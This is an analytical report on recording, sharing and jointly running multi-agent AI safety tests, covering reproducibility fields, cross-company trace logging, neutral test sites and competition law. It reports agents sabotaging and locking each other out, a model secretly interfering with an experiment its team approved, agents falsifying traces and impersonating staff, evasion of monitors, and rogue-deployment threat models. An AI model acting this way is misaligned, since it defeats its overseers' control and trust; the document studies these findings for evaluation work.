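The record should include the number of runs, the solo baseline and the full range of outcomes so that readers can weigh the evidence. Fadel and colleagues report their runs clearly. They combined three models, four topics and three random seeds to get 36 starting points. They ran each one with separated agents and then on three different networks, for 36 control runs and 108 group runs. Three methods for preserving disagreement added 108 runs each, for a total of 468. Readers can therefore see that the evidence rests on 36 starting points rather than 468 unrelated runs.

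The record should include the range of outcomes because an average can hide a rare disaster. If 19 groups each earn $100 and one loses $900, the average is still $50. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) proposes a standard package for agent tests that includes the spread of results and the limits of the conditions tested.

The last two fields are the availability of traces and the changes that would make the result outdated. For traces, the record should state who holds them, how complete they are, how long they will be kept and who may ask to see them.

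Even a complete record won't allow an exact replay. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) saved its settings, every raw response and every retry, but the companies hosting the models don't make their random seeds available. Running the model yourself doesn't fully solve this. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that even a model that always picks the likeliest next word can give different answers depending on which other requests the computer is processing at the time. An outside team should therefore try to match how often each outcome occurs rather than reproduce the transcripts.

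The record should also specify in advance what would count against its conclusion. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For example, "No agent removed another's access in these 120 runs, according to the machine's own log" comes much closer to meeting this standard than "These agents work together safely", which specifies none of the four.

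Under Zhao's rule, one confirmed exception contradicts a claim that every action complied. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each action complied. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor should name the missing record instead of assuming compliance.

### A worked record

The table fills in the eleven fields for Anthropic's test of three agents with incompatible goals, using its August 2026 account.

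| Field | What Anthropic published | What an outside team would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions and settings | Model names, including Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5, and the harness (Claude Code) | Exact versions of the models and harness, and all settings |
| Mixture and roles | Three instances of one model, each with a different target language | The languages used in each run, and whether the agents started together |
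| Instructions | A summary: move a Python program to another language, with no initial knowledge of the other agents | The full text, including any advice on when to stop or ask a person |
| Channels | Examples of notes left in files and code changes | Every way the agents could reach each other or a person |
| Permissions | Examples of agents locking each other out | Each agent's exact access rights |
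| Shared resources | A fourth virtual machine holding the program | A copy of that machine as it was at the start |
| Number of runs | 120 per model, over four hours | The number of failed or excluded runs |
| Solo baseline | None | Runs with one agent working alone |
| Range of outcomes | The share of runs with each of four endings, and the time taken to settle | The result of every run, and the rules for sorting them |
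| Traces | Short extracts | The full traces, or terms for seeing them |
| What would make it out of date | Only the publication date | A list of changes that call for a rerun |

An outside team could build a similar test from the published account. But if its agents fought more or less often than Anthropic's, the team couldn't tell whether the difference came from the models, the wording of the instructions or the access rights. The most useful additions would be the full instructions, the starting state of the shared machine and the rules for classifying how each run ended.

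A baseline run with one agent would show whether it can finish the job in four hours and whether it does anything drastic without a rival. I would add a second control in which three agents have the same target language. If they also sabotage each other, the conflict comes partly from sharing a machine, not only from incompatible goals.

The outside team would also need to know how close a match to expect. If the 98% truce rate for Mythos 5 means 118 of 120 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 94% to over 99%, so a truce in 95% of the outside team's runs would not contradict Anthropic's result.

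Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish everything, since the full traces would contain working sabotage code, for example. But a record can list what material exists and who may see it without making the material public.

### Joining traces from different organisations

In Anthropic's test, one company held all the traces. When agents belong to different companies, each company sees only part of what happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but couldn't tell whose agents were behind it. OpenAI had separately noticed something odd in its own tests, but nobody could attribute the attack until the two investigations were connected.

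Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link an agent to the hosting company's logs afterwards, without requiring every agent to carry an identifier. An investigator puts something distinctive, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it, and the company hosting the model searches its logs for that code within a narrow time window. This works only while the agent is still active and only if an outside company hosts its model.

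In a planned test, it is much easier to agree on identifiers beforehand. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) compares an identifier for a single instance to a product's serial number. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains that ordinary login tokens can't connect an agent's dealings with different companies or link a subagent to the agent that created it. Each entry in a joined trace therefore needs separate identifiers for the instance, its parent (if any), and the message or action. The Agent2Agent protocol already gives each task an identifier that both sides could log.

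The companies also need a common clock, or a way to correct for the difference between their clocks. Suppose company A's agent sends an offer at 10:00:05.0, and company B's log shows it arriving at 10:00:03.2, apparently before it was sent. B's agent replies at 10:00:04.0, and the reply reaches A at 10:00:06.2. If messages take equally long in each direction, then

error in B's clock = ((3.2 − 5.0) + (4.0 − 6.2)) / 2 = −2.0 seconds

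Agent B's clock was two seconds slow, and each message took 0.2 seconds. An investigator studying a price agreement who didn't correct for the clock error could easily be wrong about which agent moved first.

The third requirement is a log that shows signs of tampering. The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data that changes if the data changes. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it:

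fingerprint of entry i = hash(entry i, fingerprint of entry i − 1)

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) uses a chain of log entries for agents from different organisations, in which each entry stores a hash of the previous one. If someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Each entry also holds the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool used and a hash of what the agent sent to the tool, and the organisation signs the entry.

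A chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. A company that runs its own log can also change the log and then rebuild the whole chain, so *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that such a log doesn't remove the need to trust its operator. If the company gave another party a copy of the latest fingerprint every hour, it could no longer rewrite entries made before the last copy without being caught.

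An advantage of tests involving several companies is that their logs can be checked against each other. If company A's log shows a message sent to company B, B's log should show it received. The software around the agents should write both logs, because agents have falsified their own traces. For indirect channels, such as a shared price list, whoever runs the shared system has to keep a third log.

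### The cost to privacy and trade secrets

Joined traces can expose sensitive information about users and companies. An identifier that stays the same everywhere would let companies combine their records of one person's purchases. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could also use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. A trace may also reveal a company's instructions, its tools and the model behind its product, all details that the Agent2Agent protocol is designed to keep hidden.

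Storing hashes instead of the original text hides the text less well than it seems to. Suppose an entry contains only the hash of an offer between $1 and $100. A computer can hash all 9,901 possible prices in whole cents almost instantly and find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the offer before hashing it, and giving that value only to an investigator.

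A reasonable compromise is for companies to share the identifiers, times and protected hashes, while each keeps its own full traces. If something goes wrong, an agreed investigator can request the relevant parts and use the hashes to check that nobody has changed them. Companies can create new identifiers for each test so that they can't be used to track anyone across tests. Even so, the timing and number of messages may reveal something about how a product works.

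These problems are smaller in a test than in real use, because testers can invent the customers and their data. That removes most of the privacy problem but not the risk of exposing trade secrets. In real use, I think the case for logging everything is weaker, and companies might reasonably keep joined records only for actions that could do serious harm. There is also no settled system of identifiers yet, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that standards bodies still need to fill.

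### Do these records expire too fast?

A critic might say that this is a lot of work to describe a mixture of models that will exist for only a few weeks, because developers release new models so often. An old record may be of little use for predicting what current agents will do.

Besides helping with forecasts, old results show whether a problem is getting better. The finding that Mythos 5 usually reaches a truce is more informative alongside records of older models that didn't. Investigators also need to know what a developer had tested before an incident, even if every model involved has since been replaced.

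Testers can also reuse the instructions, the starting machine and the scoring rules with new models after the original result is out of date. If a test pairs ten models with each other and with themselves, replacing one model leaves 45 of the 55 pairings unchanged. At 20 runs per pairing, that saves 900 runs, but testers can reuse those results only if the records show that nothing else has changed.

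The update triggers in Reward Reports offer a way to manage this. A group record might call for a rerun whenever a developer replaces a member, changes its instructions or gives it new permissions, or after six months without any of these changes. The tester could start with a small rerun and repeat the full test only if the results differ. Each rerun would add a dated entry to the changelog and leave the old result in place. Without a list of triggers, readers may take an old pass as evidence about a group that has since changed.

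There is little reason to delete the eleven fields, since they fit on a few pages and software can fill in many of them automatically. Full traces are bulky and sensitive, and testers could delete most of them after a set period. They should keep the traces of failures, along with a random sample of ordinary runs, so that later researchers can compare them and see what was unusual about a failure.

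## How far can rival developers' models be tested together?

Anyone with accounts at several AI companies can test those companies' public models together, and independent researchers have done so. The best-known exchange between two developers and the outside assessments with the deepest access examined models one at a time, so there is very little evidence about how rivals' unreleased models would behave together.

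"Cross-company testing" can mean three things. One company may test another's model in isolation, an outside body may test several companies' models one by one, or models from different companies may take part in the same test. The models can affect each other only in the third kind of test, so the first two show only how each model behaves alone.

### One company testing another's model

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Own Safety Tests*, Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

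OpenAI (2025) ran its tests over a public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. (A filter that blocks a request before the model sees it is a safeguard of this kind.) OpenAI could also read Claude's reasoning, and published extracts. Its main results were:

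| What OpenAI tested | What it found |
|---|---|
| Putting the developer's instructions before the user's | Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) | Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less but made more false statements |
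| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

In the other direction, IBTimes UK reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests when given instructions that encouraged them to comply.

All these models are now old, so the exchange is more useful for its lessons about method. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had developed by attacking OpenAI's own models. OpenAI acknowledges that this gave Claude an advantage, because an attack built for one model may miss another's weak points. In one jailbreak test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader, so publishing the raw score alone would have made Claude look worse than it was.

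The choice of scenario can also put a rival's model at a disadvantage. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, tested models from six developers. In one scenario, a model's team went ahead with an experiment despite the model's objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11 of them. Only one other model hid any interference, in a single run. But the researchers had refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may expose that model's weaknesses more than those of other models. They warn against using the rates to rank models. With 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's rate of hidden interference is 34% to 74%.

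Two rival companies could compare their models more fairly if each wrote half of the scenarios and both ran all of them on every model. Readers could then see whether a model does worse on the half its rival wrote. But testing each model alone wouldn't show how Gemini and Claude behave when they work on the same project. The same limit applies to a much larger comparison Anthropic describes, which tested models from four companies on over 300,000 scenarios.

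### Outside bodies testing several companies' models

METR had much deeper access for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR relied on benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, real incidents and what the companies told it, but gave little weight to propensity benchmarks.

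One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving agent, a test that an outsider with a public account could not have run. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the assessment and negotiating the agreements for this access. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page that collects METR's posts, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report. They had no other editorial control, so they could keep evidence out but not rewrite the conclusions. Readers have to trust METR where the evidence is missing.

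METR thinks assessing a whole company periodically is more promising than assessing one model at its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round, from August to October 2026. Like Anthropic's Risk Report, such an assessment can cover all of a company's models together. But METR was studying harm that agents might do inside the company that runs them, which doesn't require one company's agents to interact with another's.

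Governments have also run joint tests. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third such exercise by an international network of AI safety institutes, after those in November 2024 and February 2025. The participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK.

Singapore led the half of the exercise that tested whether two models, acting separately as agents, would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. UK AISI counts about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists datasets with only 158 distinct tasks in total, so most of the 1,500 are translations. The full set is good evidence about differences between languages, but it covers far fewer than 1,500 situations.

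The agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. The two models' highest pass rates in any language were about 57% and 35%. These figures reflect both propensity and capability, because on some tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't get its tools to work. Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases. The judges were too lenient in most languages.

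The UK led the other half, on cybersecurity. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's accuracy but barely affected the other's. Giving every model the same settings can therefore put one at a disadvantage, and this would also matter in a mixed group. The agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. In a group test, an evaluator could easily blame such a failure on another company's agent.

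The institutes identified the models only by letters. This may make companies more comfortable with the results, but readers cannot compare them with other tests of the same models. The network finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, does not cover tests of agents or propensities. Members plan to give agents particular attention next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

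The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models*. CAISI could therefore host a shared test, but the companies haven't necessarily agreed to let their models exchange messages with rivals' models.

### What researchers can do with public access

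Independent researchers have mixed rivals' models more freely than companies or governments have. El Kandoussi put models from four companies in one group chat, and Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Neither study required the companies to cooperate with each other.

Rival developers' models have also competed on a live social platform. The Decoder's *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other* describes a contest that began on 15 January 2026, in which models run accounts on X and adjust their strategies according to how people respond. Early on, Claude Opus 4.5 had about 86,000 views and GPT 5.2 about 83,000. The contest amounts to a single run, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better. The models also compete mainly for people's attention and may have little effect on each other.

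Public access has several drawbacks for more controlled work, including the risk that researchers will lose it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies. It points out that companies can restrict the accounts researchers depend on, and that many block certain requests and limit what their models can do. Stanford HAI says this is meant "to prevent researchers from unearthing issues", but the blocks also hinder people who want to misuse the models. An automated filter could flag a test of sabotage or collusion as misuse.

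A test that combines several companies' models must comply with each company's terms of use, and one suspended account can prevent much of the test. If a researcher is testing ten models and the company behind three of them closes the account, 27 of the 55 possible pairings become impossible, as do 505 of the 715 groups of four, counting combinations that use the same model more than once. Getting written permission from each company before the test would reduce this risk.

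Cost depends heavily on group size. If each agent uses 1 million tokens at an average price of $5 per million, running all 55 pairings 20 times each would cost $11,000, which a university department might afford. Running all 715 groups of four 20 times each would cost $286,000, not counting the work of reading the traces.

A company can change a model, or the software around it, without changing the name customers see. If a researcher tests model A with B one week and with C the next, an unannounced update to A could look like an effect of the change in partner. Running the pairings in random order makes this mistake less likely. Repeating a small set of solo tests every day can reveal some updates, though it would miss one that only affects how A interacts with other agents.

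Another drawback is that companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. A researcher could still find an explicit price agreement in the agents' messages. But if two agents raised prices without discussing it, their reasoning might be the only direct evidence of why. METR could read the reasoning of the models it tested, and so could the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face.

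Safeguards also differ between public and internal versions. If a public model refuses to join a harmful plan, the refusal may come from a filter rather than from the model. Testing the public version is acceptable for predicting what customers will see, since they get the filter too, but it is a poor guide to the versions the developer's own staff use. The most capable models are often not yet released.

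More access would help with most of these problems, but there is no settled standard for how much to give. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026) note that an EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators need to look inside models because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

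### Options for a neutral test site

A neutral site could let companies test their unreleased models together without seeing one another's. There are at least three ways to build one, differing mainly in where the models run.

| Option | Where the models run | Who could read the agents' messages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | On each company's own computers | The site and the companies | Companies see output from rivals' models |
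| Secure site | On the site's computers | The site | The site has to guard several companies' models |
| Stand-ins | On the site's computers | The site | A stand-in may behave differently from the original |

The relay is the cheapest, because the site only passes messages between the companies' APIs. But when OpenAI's agent makes an offer to Google's, Google's computers have to process the offer, so Google could read it. This hardly matters for public models, whose output anyone can buy, but reading an unreleased model's messages could reveal what a rival is about to launch. The companies could agree not to store the messages, but the site would have difficulty checking that they complied.

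The relay can also reveal the test scenarios to the companies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for example to keep their test questions secret. If a company saw the scenarios, it could train its next model to do well on them. A neutral site therefore has to keep its scenarios secret from all the companies, as well as protecting the companies from each other.

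Running every model at one secure site avoids both problems, but the companies would have to hand over their models' weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone trying to copy the model would need them. A site holding the weights of four leading models would be a very attractive target for thieves, and it would need enough suitable hardware to run them all. Companies may reasonably refuse until the site's security is at least as good as their own.

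Each company could supply a stand-in, a smaller model trained to imitate its main one. The Cooperative AI Foundation has invited research on whether such models can faithfully represent leading agents in simulations. A company could compare its stand-in with the original in groups of its own models, but even if the two behaved alike there, they might behave differently among rivals' models.

All of these options leave open who may see the results. METR was able to write a separate private report for each company because each report was about that company's own agents. In a mixed test, telling Google why its agent gave up on a deal would also reveal what OpenAI's agent did. Replacing the names with letters doesn't help when there are only two companies, since each knows which agent was its own. Competition law may also restrict what the site can tell the companies.

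The site would have to contain the agents as well as protect confidential information. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026 in which agents in an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's real website and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data. A group of agents from several companies would need at least as much isolation from the internet as those agents did, and a complete reset between runs. But a sealed environment is less realistic, and the Cooperative AI Foundation wants testbeds to be both safe and faithful to real agents' behaviour.

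Who pays for the site could affect its independence. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes non-profit auditors funded by companies, governments and donors, with no auditor dependent on any single funder. This independence is harder to achieve for a site that tests different developers' models together, because only the developer can supply its model. Any large developer could therefore threaten to withdraw, even if another donor could replace its money.

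Under the same proposal, a company would submit a model at least a week before release, and the auditor would publish the results at launch. A week is tight but possible for a mixed test. A new model that replaces one of ten creates ten new pairings. Running each pairing 20 times for four hours would take 800 hours, or just under a week with five runs at once. Investigating anything surprising would take longer.

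Several projects from 2026 could contribute to a site where rival developers' unreleased models are tested together, but none amounts to a working one. In September, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, based on a workshop held with the Brookings Institution, called for sandboxes that test agents against other systems. Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University plan shared tools and technical sandboxes in their project *Agentic AI evaluation*. In July, the US standards agency NIST announced a platform that will grade models on its own data, as Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

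A useful first test is already possible. Companies could use a relay with public models, relax the same kinds of safeguards as in 2025, and have an outside body run the test and keep the traces. For example, the test could repeat Anthropic's experiment with three agents that had incompatible goals, using one agent each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This would show whether the truces that Mythos 5 usually reached with copies of itself also happen with other companies' models.

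## What stops competing developers from sharing results?

Developers can probably share most findings from past tests without breaking competition law, though the rules are unclear enough to make their lawyers cautious. The harder problem is that disclosing a failure hurts the company that does it, while its rivals get much of the benefit. Disclosure can expose trade secrets, help attackers, bring bad publicity and start disputes over blame.

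### What competition law allows

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, warns that a joint pause in AI development could be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing when to bring products to market.

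US courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason, although they may also treat an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement on prices. They consider how concentrated the market is and whether the information is recent, specific and private. Market concentration counts against the companies that make the leading models, because there are only a few of them.

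The EU's rule is Article 101 of its founding treaty. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, even a single disclosure of plans for future prices or output can be illegal, without proof that it affected the market. The authorities presume that a company receiving a rival's plans will use them, unless it publicly objects or reports the exchange. The legality of other exchanges depends on their likely effects, and companies can defend an agreement whose benefits reach consumers.

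The table applies these rules to a joint test. The ratings are inferences from the general rules, not decisions by a court.

| Information | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Future prices or discounts | High | Rivals could match them instead of competing |
| Planned release dates | High | A company that knows its rival is months away has less reason to hurry |
| Capabilities of an unreleased model | High | Rivals learn what the company is about to sell |
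| A failure in an unreleased model | Medium | This is a safety finding, but it may also reveal a delay |
| A past failure in a public model | Low | Any customer could have found it |
| Test scenarios and scoring rules | Low | They contain no prices or plans |

In its *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI start-ups, asks for explicit protection for AI evaluation and for sharing information about misuse. But it says exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect".

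Pooling results can make them less sensitive, but this works badly when few companies take part. Suppose two developers contribute equal numbers of runs, and a neutral body publishes only their combined failure rate of 12%. If one developer's own rate was 4%, it can work out that its rival's was 2 × 12 − 4 = 20%. With five developers, it could work out only the other four's average rate.

Under a 1996 safe harbour for health care, US antitrust agencies generally would not challenge an exchange of price or cost data if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed, none accounting for more than 25% of any figure. The agencies withdrew the policy in 2023. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF asks them to restore it and add further protection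 for aggregated, anonymised or older data.

Those conditions would fit AI testing poorly. A test of three companies' models would have too few contributors to meet them, and Anthropic's four releases in 15 weeks show how much can change in three months. But the policy was meant for prices and costs, so safety findings may not need such strict conditions.

The International Center for Law & Economics proposes safe harbours for collaborations with a market share of up to 20%, or 25% for joint research. Leading developers running a test together could easily exceed both limits, depending on how a court defined the market. They would then lose the certainty that a safe harbour provides, though exceeding the limits wouldn't make the test illegal.

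### The subscribers' suit and the proposed waiver

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. He said the US government should mediate talks between the companies, or at least enable them, and would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin.

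Six days later, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. The four named plaintiffs hope to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press). They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. They also cite a July statement on slowing automated AI development, signed by senior staff at several laboratories.

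The plaintiffs are suing over an alleged agreement to restrain development. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption, and even a win for them wouldn't make it illegal to share a failure rate. But the suit shows how quickly public statements about safety can lead to litigation, which is expensive even for a company that wins. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the claims by early December.

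The request for a waiver has met with scepticism. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley also opposed an exemption, Huamani reports. But at one stage earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

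These arguments are partly about different proposals. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Neither is the same as permission to exchange test results. A US official quoted in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* was more open to safety work in general, saying that enforcers need to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

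Most antitrust experts in a November survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. The survey report, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), quotes seven unnamed respondents. One cited a 1978 case in which engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence for restricting competition. However, the Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so the experts might object less to sharing results.

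Guidance on collaboration between competitors has been slow to arrive. In December 2024, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew the guidelines they had issued in 2000. They asked for comments on new ones in February 2026 and were still working on them in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, several of the experts were still asking for guidance on AI.

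Companies don't have to wait for an antitrust waiver. They can describe a planned test to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the test. They can also notify the government of a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason to the venture, and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, likewise argues that existing options leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

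*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny could prevent even clearly beneficial collaboration. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because a company that doesn't want to share for other reasons can also cite antitrust risk.

### Trade secrets and dangerous findings

A trace can reveal a company's instructions and tools, as well as reasoning that a rival could use to train its own model. US and EU law protect trade secrets only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Sharing a trace under a confidentiality agreement normally preserves that protection, but the agreement can't stop a rival's engineers from remembering what they have read.

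Companies can often share a finding without the full trace. A developer that found that one sentence in its instructions caused a failure, as Vaid did, could share that sentence, the mixture of models and the number of runs that failed, and keep the rest of its instructions private. It would first have to check that the failure still occurs when generic instructions replace the private ones. If it doesn't, the failure may depend on the private instructions, and an outside body might have to run the test.

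Publishing some findings would help attackers. A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the maker and gives it time, often 90 days, to release a fix before publishing. This is harder when the finding is a message that makes agents sabotage each other. Several developers may need to change their models, so more people have to know about the weakness before anyone has fixed it, and retraining a model can take longer than patching a program.

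Sharing only with a chosen group reduces the danger but may create a competition problem by putting companies outside the group at a disadvantage. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave companies such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft early access to Mythos for defensive security work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* quotes some antitrust experts warning that the coalition risks breaking Section 1. The institute, which favours light regulation, therefore wants safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity work.

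### Bad publicity and blame

Sharing a finding can lead to government action against the company whose model failed. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government then told Anthropic to fix a jailbreak or withdraw the affected models, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that the kind of weakness Amazon had flagged eventually led to export controls on Anthropic. Companies and officials had no agreed scale for rating how serious a jailbreak was, and one source thought such a scale might have prevented the controls.

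This is one unusual case, and Anthropic did not choose to disclose the problem. But a company deciding whether to share a list of its failures with rivals could reasonably worry that one of them would contact the government. Lawsuits and government investigations over incidents give it another reason to be careful about what it puts in writing.

Publishing failures can also make a company look worse than its rivals. If one developer publishes ten group failures and another publishes none, readers can't tell whether the second has safer models or just didn't look as hard. It helps if both companies publish their scenarios and the number of runs, and helps more if they use the same scenarios.

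Personal rivalry probably adds to the distrust. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photo at a summit, and that Altman had accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". Their companies nevertheless tested each other's models in 2025 and published the results, so rivalry doesn't rule out cooperation.

Disputes over blame arise only when models are tested in groups. Suppose agents from companies A and B lock each other out of a shared machine in 30 of 100 runs. When the tester replaces either agent with a standard one, this happens in only 2 of 100 runs. Each company can truthfully say that the failure nearly disappears without the other's model. The same was true of the two GPT-3.5 copies that had learned different rules for emergency vehicles.

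More runs won't settle such a dispute, because the failure depends on the combination of models. The companies could agree before the test to report such a failure as a result for the pair and to publish the replacement runs alongside it. That would still leave open who should make the change, which may depend on which fix is cheaper or does less damage elsewhere. Sometimes the best fix is to change the access rights to the shared machine.

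### Why each company waits for the other

A payoff table shows how these drawbacks discourage sharing. Suppose a company gains 3 when its rival discloses a finding, because it can fix the same problem sooner, and loses 2 when it discloses its own, through legal work, lost secrets and bad publicity. These numbers are invented. Each cell lists the first company's payoff first.

| | Second company shares | Second company keeps quiet |
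|---|---|---|
| First company shares | 1, 1 | −2, 3 |
| First company keeps quiet | 3, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each company is better off by 2 if it keeps quiet, whatever the other does. So both keep quiet and get 0, although each would get 1 if both shared.

Repeated exchanges can change this, as they can for sellers tempted to undercut each other. Suppose that neither company ever shares again after one keeps quiet. If b is the benefit of a rival's disclosure, c is the cost of one's own, and δ is again the chance of another round, continuing to share pays when

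δ ≥ c / b

With these numbers, cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least 2/3. If clearer law and better confidentiality halved a developer's loss from disclosure, from 2 to 1, the minimum chance would fall to 1/3. Legal protection can therefore make cooperation easier to sustain even if developers still lose something by disclosing results.

A neutral body could also hold each company's report until both have submitted one. A company that keeps quiet then learns nothing, so it can no longer gain the 3 without losing the 2. But a company can still submit something trivial. A joint test run by an outside body largely avoids this, because the body already has the results. Before the test, when neither company knows whose model will do badly, they can also agree on what the body will disclose.

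The table omits a benefit of sharing failures that occur only when two companies' agents interact. Telling the rival about such a failure may lead it to change its model, which also protects the first company's customers. If this benefit were worth more than 2 to the first company, it would share regardless of what the rival did. Companies may therefore be more willing to share these failures than failures of a single model, at least privately with the other company involved.

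### What the Frontier Model Forum covers

The main existing channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
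- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them.
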